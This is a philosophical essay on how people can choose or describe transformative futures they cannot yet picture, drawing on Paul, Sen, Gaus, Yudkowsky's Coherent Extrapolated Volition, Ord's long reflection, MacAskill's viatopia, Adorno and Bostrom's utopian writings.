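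This is the kind of good that Lear had described, one that people could grasp only once it had come. A Crow leader extended the word, so the case does not depend on an outsider's idea of what Crow life should be. But it is weak evidence that the hope was right. Such a vague hope would have fitted many outcomes, so Bergson's warning about hindsight applies, and Lear had directed the institute that helped bring about the exhibition. He recalled that when he first spoke on the reservation, the elders wanted practical advice on how the Jews had survived as a people, and did not know whether the Crow would still exist in fifty years.

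### Choosing in order to find out

Unlike the Crow, the prospective parent in L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) can still refuse the change by choosing not to have a child. She does not know what parenthood will be like, and she must also consider that it may change what she wants.

Under the usual theory of rational choice, a woman deciding whether to have a child should give each outcome a value, multiply it by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Suppose she could fill in the values. She might now give a childless life a value of 7 and parenthood 4, but know that as a parent she would give them 3 and 9. She should then stay childless according to her present values but have the child according to her later ones, and the theory doesn't specify which set to use.

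Asking people who have already made the change helps less than one would expect. Paul imagines having the chance to become a vampire. Every friend who has done it recommends it and adds that no human could understand. Their lives may be better, or the change may simply have made them approve of being vampires. The same doubt applies to Chokr's question, since people who have grown up with a new way of life will tend to judge it by standards they learned from it.

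Paul proposes that the chooser ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become, instead of trying to work out whether she will enjoy it. She can answer the first question now, because she can know that she wants to find something out without knowing what she will find.

One objection to choosing a change for the discovery it offers is that almost any great change offers discovery, including addiction and going blind. Paul can reply that people know some outcomes, such as being eaten by a shark, are bad without having experienced them. But then the choice rests partly on ordinary knowledge of what is bad. The prospect of discovery is also little help in choosing between two unknown lives. Someone torn between having children and entering a convent would learn something irreplaceable either way. If she wants one discovery more than the other, she is probably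 relying on a picture of those lives that, on Paul's account, she cannot trust.

Discovery is an even weaker reason for a person who chooses on behalf of others. The prospective parent may risk her own happiness to satisfy her curiosity, though her choice also affects her child. Plenty Coups was choosing for a whole people, most of whom would gladly have done without the discovery. He could recommend the alliance because it might save their country, a good they already understood.

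## Telling better from worse without knowing the end

Plenty Coups did not have to know what a good Crow life would look like in a hundred years to think that keeping the land was better than losing it. Judgments like this give people a direction, but it is less clear what the direction amounts to when nobody can say where it leads. Some directions can be followed without knowing of any destination, as when a traveller who has never heard of the North Pole walks north by compass, but others, such as "towards home", depend on there being a destination.

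A writer who cannot describe the end of a change might still show its direction by comparing situations along the way. The writer might also refer to the end without describing it, or leave the end open and describe the conditions in which people could choose it well.

### Ranking two things without a third

In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2008) defended comparative judgment against political philosophers who try to work out what a perfectly just society would be. He asked how such a theory would compare the United States, where more than 40 million people then had no medical insurance, with the same country after it had insured them and changed nothing else. Neither country is perfectly just, so a theory that only separates the just from the unjust classes both as unjust and cannot rank them. Eighteenth-century opponents of slavery likewise did not need to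 cure every other injustice to know that abolition would be an improvement.

Sen thought that a comparison concerns only the two things compared. A person can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without knowing what the perfect picture would be. According to a review in La Vie des idées, his book makes the same point with mountains. A surveyor who wants to know whether Kilimanjaro or Mount McKinley is higher has to measure both, and knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world does not help.

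Knowing what is best can be useless for choosing between other options. *Sen's Modest Justice* supposes that perfect justice requires a single global state. This does not tell us whether Brazil or Slovakia should have a seat on the UN Security Council today. Nor is the option that most resembles the ideal always the better one. In Sen's example, someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine than the white is.

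Comparing societies is harder than comparing mountains, because everyone agrees on how to measure height. The review objects that people who compare societies must first decide what to measure, such as liberty or happiness, and that this choice is part of the dispute about justice. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) adds that people who compare complicated cases, such as two welfare states, rely on principles of ideal justice whether they admit it or not. An account of equal opportunity is one such principle.

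Comparison needs a standard, but that standard need not describe the best society. A nurse who believes less pain is better can rank two treatments without picturing a perfect body. Sen accepted that reasonable standards conflict. In his example, three children want the same flute. One is the only one who can play it, another is so poor that he has no other toys, and the third made it. Sen did not think that reason must favour one child. He was content with an incomplete ranking, which places one arrangement above another only if every reasonable standard does. Such a ranking can't settle who gets the flute, but it can place a famine below a year of ordinary harvests.

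Estlund points out in *Just and Juster* that if we can order the available options from less just to more just, we can choose well among them without even deciding where injustice begins. For that purpose, it wouldn't matter whether slavery was unjust, as long as we knew that the alternatives were juster.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes progress *to* a goal from progress *from* a problem. Medicine progresses from a problem when doctors learn to cure a disease, and they can recognize that progress without knowing what perfect health would be. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher treats ethics the same way, using the abolition of slavery as one of his main cases.

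Kitcher's idea suits writing about transformative change because a writer can describe a future by what it lacks. Edward Jenner published his work on vaccination in 1798, so a Londoner in 1800 could say that London would be better without smallpox, other things being equal, and needed no concept of software to say so. But other things are seldom equal, and the Londoner could not have weighed the end of smallpox against deaths in car crashes, since nobody had thought of cars.

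We also need some way to tell real problems from mere complaints, because slave owners complained about abolition. Kitcher tests a complaint by asking whether it would survive a discussion in which everyone affected took part, used the best information available and took one another's wishes seriously. No actual discussion meets these conditions, so Kitcher still needs an ideal way of deciding, even though he does without an ideal society.

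### The society that stops at six

The philosopher John Simmons replied to Sen's mountain analogy in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). Someone who only wants to know which of two small peaks is higher can ignore Everest. But someone trying to climb Everest should care more about which peak is on the way, and that may be the lower one.

Suppose that a society has seven possible arrangements, and that they stand in a row so that each is only slightly different from its neighbours. Their scores for justice are:

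4, 5, 6, 3, 2, 7, 10

The society starts at a place that scores 4 and can move one place at a time. If it accepts only improvements, it moves to 5, then to 6, and stops, because the next place scores 3. All its comparisons are correct, but it will never reach the place that scores 10, because the only way there is through the 3 and the 2.

Whether the society should cross depends on how long it expects to last. Suppose each move takes a generation. Over four generations, staying at 6 gives a total of 24, while crossing gives 3 + 2 + 7 + 10, or 22. After five generations, crossing is ahead, 32 to 30. But the first two generations have less justice than if the society had stayed, and they never benefit from the later gains, so the total won't satisfy anyone who objects to adding up justice across different people's lives.

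The political philosopher Gerald Gaus called this dilemma "The Choice" in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). In a later reply to critics, Gaus (2018) describes a society that can leave public goods, private goods, incomes and employment each to the market, to officials or to a vote. At present officials provide the public goods and the market does everything else, which scores 50. For a certain kind of socialist, the ideal is to leave private goods to the market and put the rest to a vote, which scores 100. Voting on public goods alone would bring the society closer to this ideal, but if incomes stay unequal, rich people may control the vote, and the score falls to 40. Letting officials set incomes would raise the score to 60, but it would also give power to experts and so move the society away from the self-government that the ideal requires.

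Dips like this appear when institutions affect one another. In COSMOS + TAXIS's *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018), the social scientist Scott Page gives the example of a university where officials decide who teaches which class and students bid for places with a fixed budget of university money. The officials can use the bids to see which teachers the students want. In the best arrangement, the professors would vote on who teaches what. But if the university introduces the vote and changes nothing else, the professors may form blocs and trade votes, and the information from the bids goes unused.

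To show how common the dilemma is, Gaus borrowed a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman with *N* features, where the contribution of each depends on *K* others. When *K* is zero and the landscape is smooth, changing one feature never alters the worth of another, so a society can reach the top by improving them one by one. When *K* is *N* − 1 and the landscape is most rugged, every feature depends on all the rest, and the score of one arrangement is no guide to the score of its neighbour. In the symposium, the philosopher David Wiens concludes that nobody needs to know the ideal on the smooth landscape, because step-by-step improvement is enough, and that on the most rugged one, knowing the ideal helps only people who can judge every arrangement exactly. Simmons is therefore right only about landscapes in between. Most actual societies are probably there, since some of their institutions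 are closely linked and others hardly at all.

### How well anyone can see the ten

Gaus doubted that anyone could know the 10 was there, so he did not conclude that the society at 6 should set off for it. His small example allows 81 arrangements, and with ten things to organise there would be 59,049. He asks what life would be like if the market provided public goods, officials distributed private goods, voters set incomes and the market allocated jobs. Social scientists have studied almost nothing of the kind. Gaus thinks people who got part of the way to an ideal would almost certainly revise their opinion of it, and might find that they had already passed it.

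Suppose the 7 and the 10 in the row of scores may both be wrong, and that if they are, the true scores are 4 and 5. Over ten generations, staying at 6 gives a total of 60. Crossing gives 82 if the estimates are right and 44 if they are wrong. Crossing is therefore the better bet only if the probability that the estimates are right is above 16/38, or about 42 per cent, which is a lot of confidence to have about a society nobody has seen.

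This calculation also needs more than Sen's comparisons. A ranking shows that 10 is better than 6 and 6 is better than 2, but not whether the gain is worth the loss.

A society can improve its estimates by asking people who think differently. Gaus relies here on Page's Diversity Prediction Theorem, which states that the squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the true score of some distant arrangement is 6, and three people guess 10, 7 and 4. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 4, which average 7. The average guess is also 7, and the squared distances of the guesses from it are 9, 0 and 9, which gives a variance of 6. The group's squared error is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, the same as its best member's.

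But the theorem doesn't guarantee a small error. If all three had guessed 10, the spread would have been zero and the group would have been as wrong as each of them. People who grow up in the same century are likely to share some mistakes about distant societies. A group also has to agree on what it is scoring, but Gaus thinks that the more its members' outlooks differ, the less they will agree on which society is ideal.

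Sen is right that people can compare two arrangements without knowing the best one, and Simmons does not deny it. Simmons is right that a series of sound comparisons may still end in the wrong place. But avoiding that mistake does not require knowing the ideal. If people in the society at 6 could see just three places ahead, they would have a reason to cross the dip to the 7, even if nobody had imagined the 10. They would still be comparing arrangements, but ones that are further apart. Gaus doubts how far ahead people can make such comparisons, and his doubts count against Simmons more than against Sen, because a perfect society is usually further off than the next reform.

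The society in the example also has a great advantage over real ones, because somebody has listed all seven of its arrangements. Transformative change may lead to arrangements that nobody can yet describe, let alone score. People can therefore use comparison to find a better direction, as they can tell which way is up on a hillside, but not to identify a destination.

### Pointing before describing

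Perhaps people can refer to the place without describing it. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people had done this with water long before anyone knew its composition. Speakers used "water" for whatever was the same kind of stuff as the samples in their rivers and cups, and chemists later found that it was H₂O.

Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Yet Putnam held that "water" on Earth already referred only to H₂O, because that was the liquid speakers there had around them. Someone from Earth who called XYZ "water" would have been wrong, although no test of the time could have shown it.

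People could talk about water before chemists found out what it was. If values worked the same way, people could aim at a good they could not describe. They might call it "what we would value on reflection" and leave later generations to find out what it is. The comparison is appealing because it would explain how people now could be seriously mistaken about the good and still be talking about it.

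But this depends on having samples. We have some, such as friendship, relief from pain and the pleasure of finding something out, and we could try to use "good" for whatever they have in common. But samples don't always share a nature. Putnam mentioned jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If friendship and discovery are good for unrelated reasons, pointing at them does not pick out one thing for everybody to move towards. Our samples also all come from lives people have already lived. We have none from a transformed future, whose goods might or might not be of the same kind. Radical hope is hope for goods we cannot yet point at, which is why it is hard to say what would fulfil it.

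The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons gave another reason for doubt in the early 1990s. They imagined a Twin Earth whose people use "good" much as we do, to praise acts and decide what to do, though the word tracks a different property there. When people on Earth call H₂O "water" and people on Twin Earth call a different substance, XYZ, "water", they mean different things by the word, so they aren't disagreeing. But if we called an act good and the people of Twin Earth denied it, we would seem to disagree. So "good" probably does not get its meaning from local samples as "water" does.

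"What we would value on reflection" may be more like "the trillionth digit of pi". People could refer to that digit before anyone had worked it out, and without a sample of it, because the rules of arithmetic allow only one answer. Similarly, our present minds and some method of reflecting might determine what we would come to value. The phrase would then refer to something, even if nobody had the concepts to describe it. But while every correct method of calculating pi gives the same digit, nobody has shown that every good way of reflecting leads to the same values. Until someone does, the phrase may fit several things, or nothing.

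### Describing the conditions instead of the answer

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to tell better from worse without knowing the end. He meant it as a goal for a very powerful AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help will give him box B. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI do the same for humanity. It would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where these improved wishes agreed.

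Fred would thank his helper as soon as he opened the box, but Yudkowsky recognised that other cases would be harder. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an improved wish to the person as they are now. At a medium distance, the person would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. He considered letting somebody look at the outcome beforehand and veto it. But a judge who vetoes whatever looks strange will block the discoveries that reflection was meant to make, and one who lets strange things through can't catch the mistakes. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord has people do the reflecting. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, to think about what would be best, and only then carry it out. He calls the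 middle stage the long reflection.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who had promoted the long reflection with Ord, treats it in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as one kind of viatopia. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what such a future is like. He compares it to the position of a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that an education will keep options open, or of lost travellers who make for high ground to see where they are. Utopians, by contrast, choose an end and aim at it, and MacAskill thinks their record is bad. The opposite approach, which the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopian and Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill doubts that this will be enough if superintelligent AI brings many huge problems at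 once. People would have to decide whether to hurry AI along for the sake of cures and wealth, or slow it down to become wiser and safer first. Solving problems one at a time does not settle that choice, and people might take the quick gain and lose the larger one, like the society that stopped at 6.

We can use the row of scores to work out how much it would be worth to find out first whether the 7 and the 10 are real. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that they are, and suppose the society at 6 could settle the question by spending one generation on it.

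| Plan over ten generations | Total if the 7 and 10 are real | Total if they are mistakes | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cross at once | 82 | 44 | 59.2 |
| Find out first, then cross only if they are real | 78 | 60 | 67.2 |

Each further generation of inquiry would lower the expected total by 1.6, so even five generations would be worth it. With a longer future, the society could reflect for much longer and still benefit, which is Ord's reason for patience.

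The calculation assumes that people can find out about the 10 while they are still at 6, and Gaus argues that they often can't. People may learn some facts about a way of life only by living it. MacAskill's version can allow for this better than a long debate could, because he wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible, and small groups could try some of them. But such experiments show how a few volunteers live among neighbours who live differently, which may be a poor guide to how a whole world would live.

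MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He models it on what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, which are things rational people want whatever else they want. Sen had criticised Rawls because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A disabled person, for example, can do far less with the same income than a non-disabled person. Societies may differ in the same way, so that one uses its wealth to deliberate well while another, equally wealthy, spends it on spectacle.

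Things useful for almost any end are also useful for bad ones. Bostrom expected a superintelligence with almost any goal to want resources and better technology, and a tyrant would want most of what is on MacAskill's list too. MacAskill therefore adds conditions for choosing well. People should have the ability and the motive to reflect on their values, collective deliberation should let better arguments win over time, and decisions should help people get what they value. These conditions better distinguish a viatopia from a rich tyranny, but they are harder to agree on, because people who disagree about values often disagree about which arguments are better.

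### Whether reflection has one end

Even when people agree on the facts and argue honestly, the result may depend on the procedure. The Marquis de Condorcet found a simple example in the eighteenth century. Three groups of equal size rank three futures from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. If everyone votes first between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The order of the votes determines which future wins, even though nobody changes their mind or votes dishonestly.

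The views one person reaches on reflection can also depend on the order in which they meet arguments. Someone who reads the best case for equality at twenty and for liberty at forty may end up with different views from someone who reads them in the opposite order. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that a person has many possible improved selves, who may disagree, and that there may be no fact about which of them to follow. He thought the person might partly have to choose, and that the choice would help make them who they are. If so, the phrase "what we would value on reflection" does not yet refer to anything when people first use it.

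The most hopeful reply is that good reflection will converge on the same answers. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, and that their defenders had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. But these theories developed within one tradition, and their defenders had been reading each other for two centuries. Their agreement would be weak evidence of where people from a very different tradition, or minds unlike ours, would end up.

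Yudkowsky's method does not require complete agreement, since the AI would act only where people's improved wishes coincide. In Condorcet's example, it would bring about none of the three futures. This caution gives great weight to whatever happens when nobody acts, which one of the groups may find intolerable. But if the groups all ranked some future D last, the method could still rule it out. People might therefore agree, after reflection, on what to avoid even if they still disagreed about what to pursue, much as Sen can use an incomplete ranking to condemn a famine without deciding who should get the flute.

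People with different ends could also compromise. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill takes this possibility seriously because he doubts that everyone will converge on the same ends. If one group cares mostly about distant galaxies and another about life on Earth, each can have nearly all it wants. Compromise works less well when one group's ideal includes preventing the other's, and a group that makes threats may get more than its share.

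The series also argues that the best futures are a narrow target, partly because a future's value may be the product of many factors. If ten factors matter and people get each of them 90 per cent right, they end up with 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent of what was possible. A compromise that looked generous to everyone could therefore lose most of the value, and nobody could tell without knowing what the ten factors were.

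Gaus would rather give up on a shared ideal, because he thinks a free society with many outlooks will never agree on one. He thinks such a society does best as what he calls an Open Society, where people live under common rules and keep exploring different ideas of justice. Like a viatopia, an Open Society keeps many futures possible, but Gaus doesn't expect the exploration to finish.

Someone must still protect the conditions for deciding well while people are deciding. Hanson objected in 2021 that the long reflection would need something like a world government, strong enough to stop anyone from making a large and irreversible change before the rest had finished thinking. Such a government might never let the reflection end. MacAskill wants the structures of a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, and also wants to keep options open. These aims conflict if different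 procedures lead to different ends, because a society that made its way of deciding permanent would rule out every future that only some other way could reach.

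## Whether good futures should be pictured at all

MacAskill and Ord would leave the choice of an ideal society to people who have had longer to think, but they don't object to imagining one in the meantime. Some critics do object. Most of them are on the political left and want a very different society themselves, but they think picturing it makes it harder to reach.

### Recipes and images

In the 1873 afterword to the second German edition of *Capital*, Karl Marx answered a reviewer's complaint that he only analysed the existing economy. Marx said that he did not write recipes for the cook-shops (sellers of hot meals) of the future.

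Marx had seen many detailed plans for future societies. The French socialist Charles Fourier, for example, had planned communities of about 1,620 people, assigned refuse collection to children, and expected the sea to turn into a kind of lemonade. Marx objected to planning a new society in advance, and not only because such plans were silly. He thought that a new society would grow out of conflicts within the old one, and that the workers who made it would learn what it needed as they went. Anyone who fixed its arrangements beforehand would be instructing people who would understand them better.

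This argument resembles Popper's about the growth of knowledge, although Popper counted Marx among his targets. Marx's argument works well against instructions but less well against tentative descriptions, which he sometimes gave himself. In 1875 he described a first stage of communism in which workers would receive certificates for the hours they had worked and exchange them for goods that took as many hours to make. He expected this stage to carry the "birthmarks" of the old society, and he inferred its features from that society.

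The German philosopher Theodor Adorno went further and compared his refusal to picture a good future to the biblical ban on images of God. As *Adorno on Hope* explains, he believed the world that had produced the Holocaust was so bad that it tainted what people could imagine as well as what they could know. Someone who tried to imagine everything as different would still be imagining it from the present, and the result would be distorted. Adorno's example was the socialist idea of a "fullness of life", in which everybody can satisfy every desire. He thought this ideal was inseparable from greed. It promises to satisfy all the wants that people have picked up in a greedy society, whether or not they are worth having.

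Adorno discussed the ban on picturing utopia on German radio in 1964 with Ernst Bloch, a Marxist philosopher who had spent much of his life collecting people's daydreams, from fairy tales to plans for ideal cities. Both men thought the utopian dreams that technology had fulfilled were rather modest. Adorno said that people had lost the ability to imagine that society as a whole could be completely different. Bloch quoted a line from a Brecht opera, "Something's missing", to make the point that people can feel a lack without being able to say what would fill it. They agreed that the way to think about utopia is to reject particular evils that exist now. Adorno also admitted that people forbidden to picture a better world can end up despising the wish for one.

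If the present world distorts our ideas of what is good, as Adorno holds, it might equally distort our ideas of what is bad, and then we could not trust criticisms of that world either. Adorno's best answer to this objection is that we can recognize suffering as bad without relying on our ideas about it. A person in pain knows at once that the pain should stop. But a person enjoying a friend's company also seems to know at once that it is good, so this answer allows at least some knowledge of what is good.

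### What utopias reveal about their authors

The literary critic Fredric Jameson wanted people to keep writing utopias but to read them differently. Webb quotes his view that their deepest political function is to bring home "our constitutional inability to imagine Utopia itself". A utopia's failure shows readers how far their own society has limited what they can imagine. Jameson called his position "anti-anti-utopianism" because he still wished for utopia even though he thought nobody could picture it.

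In *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More imagined a society without money or private property, where people worked only six hours a day. That society still put every household under its oldest man and gave the dirtiest work to slaves. A modern reader sees at once that More could not imagine doing without these arrangements, and may suspect that modern utopias have similar gaps.

But More's book is better evidence that imagination has limits than that it must fail altogether, since he did imagine a six-hour day. Jameson's claim is also hard to test, because a critic can always call a disappointing utopia a sign of our imprisonment and an attractive one flattery.

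The novelist Ursula Le Guin denied that science fiction was about the future. In a 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, her novel about a planet whose people are neither male nor female for most of each month, she wrote that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive". She described the androgyny as a thought experiment, not a forecast, and thought it showed something about people as they already are.

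Le Guin was describing what novelists try to do, and a book can do more than its author intends. The atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's fiction helped Szilard see what a chain reaction would mean. Still, her remark is a useful warning against treating the details of a novel as evidence about what will happen.

### Why descriptions of utopia put readers off

Other writers would like good pictures of the future and wonder why there are so few. Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, gives three reasons. A utopia sounds dull because it has no conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships from facing difficulties. It sounds homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of living, and the reader imagines everybody being made to follow them. It sounds alien because people value many things they could not list, and when those things are absent,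 they notice only that something is missing.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried this on *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. He read a summary in which people work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess and tennis. Each sentence described an improvement, but he found himself picturing fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

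Karnofsky also collected the most appealing utopias he could find, wrote some more, and had several hundred people rate them through Positly, an online recruitment service. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. The best-rated one let people do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. He had not expected this, because the respondents were overwhelmingly left-wing, and a utopia he had written around government did very badly. He reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that single features did much better, with "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scoring 4.5 or higher.

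The survey is only suggestive, because its respondents did not represent any country's population and the scores reflect the quality of the writing as well as the appeal of the worlds. The winning description also stated that everyone feels "happy, wealthy, and fulfilled", though a version without that promise still came third.

Arithmetic may partly explain why readers like individual features of an imagined society more than the whole. If each of five customs suits 80 per cent of readers, and liking one has nothing to do with liking another, only 0.8⁵, or about a third, will like all five. An author who adds detail therefore loses readers even if every detail is popular.

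The obvious remedy is to say less and let readers supply the details, but this can leave a good future unconvincing. In Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), the narrator lets readers decide whether a happy city has trains and washing machines. Assuming that they still don't believe in the city, the narrator adds a child locked in a cellar, on whose misery the city's happiness depends, and suggests that this makes it more credible. Karnofsky noticed the same difficulty, that an abstract utopia offends nobody but is hard to picture and so not very moving.

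He responded by describing a range of worlds. The most conservative is like ours except that nobody gets cancer. In the most radical, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time. In one world between them, people still have careers, jealousy and disappointment, but nobody has to work for food or medical care, and an artist can make a "song" in which the listener lives through fifty years of another person's life before hearing the music. In his last version, people start in a waiting room with doors to several such worlds, can arrange to come back and choose again, and can design new worlds.

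The waiting room deals with homogeneity fairly well but does nothing about alienness. A person choosing a door still has to judge a life they have never led, as a prospective parent does. Karnofsky thinks people in practice reach very different societies by small steps, and that someone who had lived through the last 300 years one step at a time might feel all right about the present, although it would horrify a person who arrived all at once.

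### A better world that would frighten us

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) takes that horror as a clue to what good futures are like. He asks readers to imagine bringing Benjamin Franklin into the early twenty-first century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. By the same reasoning, a really good future would disturb us, partly because of the improvements themselves. Utopian writers go wrong by making their worlds safe and comforting to people like themselves.

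Yudkowsky tried to write a story set in a better world where he would feel out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. He valued science as knowledge open to everyone, so he imagined a society that got rid of textbooks and thought it rude to discuss science in public, because people wanted the pleasure of discovering things for themselves. To his surprise, this world attracted him more than any he had proposed seriously, and he began to wonder whether textbooks did take the fun out of science.

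This exercise is a clever way for writers to get beyond their own tastes. But Yudkowsky could not repeat it, and his change of mind is weak evidence that the world he imagined was better, because people often grow fond of what they have made. He suspected that visualising one's better future in too much detail is a bad idea, since a world that fits its author too well can be seductive.

He also warned against arguing that an idea must be right because it is shocking. Most large changes would make things worse, and those would frighten us too. Suppose one possible future in a hundred is a great improvement, and nine in ten futures of either kind would frighten a visitor from today. Learning that a future is frightening then leaves the chance that it is an improvement at one in a hundred. Fear is therefore no reason to accept or reject a future. Franklin might also be right to be horrified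 by some things we have learned to live with.

If Yudkowsky is right, Karnofsky's ratings measure how comfortable people find a description, and are weak evidence of whether they would be glad to live in the world it describes.

### How *Letter from Utopia* tries to convey the indescribable

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is a letter to present-day humans from someone they might become. The writer admits that words cannot adequately describe the new state, and compares calling it "happy" to shooting an arrow at the moon. Bostrom tries to convey this state without a blueprint or timetable, and Utopia in the letter is neither a place nor a way of organising society.

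The letter writer begins by asking readers to recall the best moment of their lives, such as falling in love or a conversation on a terrace at night. They may remember thinking they had not known life could be like this. He says that moment was only a hint of what is possible, no closer to it than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun.

Appealing to readers' memories of their best moments gives them something that abstract utopias lack, an example of the good that they have felt themselves. It also avoids making the good the same for everyone, because readers remember different moments. These memories are good evidence that ordinary life is far from the best that people can feel. But they can't show what lies beyond them, and the letter writer says that the new life is not just more of what readers have. A remembered triumph may also have been good partly because it was rare,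 or because the person might have failed, and a life made up of such moments would lose that.

Next, Bostrom extends goods that readers already know. He says they should make life longer and safer, then expand their minds, then raise their well-being. He asks them to imagine a world without music, whose people would not know what they lacked. Similarly, he suggests, there may be other "harmonies" that we cannot hear. This is the most persuasive passage in the letter, since a species that could not hear music would be missing something. The comparison makes unknown goods believable without describing any. It doesn't show that there are many such goods, or that longer lives and larger minds would lead to them.

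Bostrom later explained what can go wrong with this method. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that a world like ours without childhood leukaemia seems simply better, but that after enough improvements the result stops being attractive. He compared this to plastic surgery, where removing a wart helps but continuing to remove things doesn't. He suggested that our aims depend on our present situation, so a life in which none of them applied would seem like somebody else's. In the letter, he avoids this problem by promising that the change can be as slow as a baby's growth into an adult. That is a reason to think people might come to like each step, but it doesn't give readers who are still at the first step a reason to like the last.

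Finally, the letter writer describes Utopia by what it lacks. The only suffering there is the trace of salt on the cheeks of those old enough to remember it, and a melting snowman is tragedy enough. Readers understand this part best because they know what suffering is. It is also the part Adorno could accept, since it rejects a known evil without picturing what replaces it. Karnofsky's respondents liked such statements best. But nobody suffers on a dead planet either, so readers still have to imagine for themselves what makes life in Utopia good.

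### A world with nothing left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well. In this "solved world", nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose, and people can alter human nature as they please. Bostrom finds the lack of any need for effort alarming, and asks what the point of living would then be.

Hammerton (2024), in his review *Deep Utopia*, explains that the problem goes beyond losing one's job. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and edits to the brain could replace study, so even self-improvement would need no effort. Removing what people dislike made the letter inviting, but here it also removes much that they value.

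Bostrom then asks which values would be left. He told Clearer Thinking that the first is pleasure, and that people dismiss it too quickly. He then adds "experience texture", which is pleasure taken in something such as beauty or truth. The third is artificial purpose, which golfers already have when they set themselves a pointless goal and accept a rule against carrying the ball to the hole. People in a solved world could also make the rules of an activity part of its goal, so that asking a machine to do it would not count.

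Readers learn more from this method than from the letter, because they can examine each value and see whether it needs scarcity. Some purposes, such as those in golf, don't. The method works less well for adding the values up. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't say how much pleasure would make up for how much lost purpose, which we would need to know before calling such a life better overall.

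Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, complains that Bostrom's book includes several stories but none set in a deep utopia. He thinks a fair test of Bostrom's vision is whether anyone can write such a story, and he doubts that he could. If scientists could calculate from people's genes and training exactly how much they could lift, he argues, a weightlifting contest would have little suspense. Bostrom keeps sport as it is while changing the knowledge and bodies that make it exciting. Yudkowsky described this mistake in 1998, when he wrote about imagining one change and filling in the rest from the present.

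Whether a life makes a good story is a poor test of whether it is worth living, since stories need trouble and most people would rather have less of it. Alexander's test is still useful because a story has to show how values affect one another in daily life, which a list of values can leave out.

### What people are being asked to work for

The main reply to the ban is that people who are asked to work for a better society, and to give up wages, comfort or safety for it, need to know what it would be like. Karnofsky adds that someone who considers only how badly the future could go will underrate what is at stake.

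There is some evidence that picturing a good society makes people readier to act for change. Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, cite research in English-speaking countries in which thinking about an ideal society had this effect on ordinary people. In their own samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States, most people favoured a modern green, primitive, futuristic or religious society. The researchers hope that these shared ideals give people in different countries common ground. They might, but people who want advanced technology and people who want to do without it would have to work for opposite things.

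Adorno's side can answer that people often act without picturing a good future. Workers strike against a factory because it is dangerous, without first designing a perfect one. This is true when the evil is present and the remedy is to stop it. The answer is less convincing when someone asks for years of sacrifice in return for benefits much later, because the people making the sacrifice have to judge whether the benefits are worth it.

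A picture also lets people see when a promise has failed. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party promised that within twenty years housing and city transport would be free and the country would have largely built communism. By 1980 anyone could see that this hadn't happened. If the party had promised only a society beyond present imagination, nobody could have shown that the promise had failed.

Critics of utopia such as Popper and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin feared that a sufficiently attractive picture of the future could excuse any amount of cruelty in pursuing it. Karnofsky thinks strong views about the present carry the same danger, and few people want to ban those. That is a fair reply, but a perfect future that lasts forever can seem to outweigh any present harm in a way that an ordinary goal such as tax reform can't. A vague promise of perfection can have this effect as easily as a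 detailed one.

### Whether pictures mislead or only date

Both sides expect pictures of the future to contain mistakes, but they disagree about what kind. Karnofsky and Bostrom expect parts of a picture to become outdated, and think people can then drop those parts and keep the rest. Adorno thinks a picture misleads because the mistake lies in the desires behind it, and people who still have those desires won't see anything to correct.

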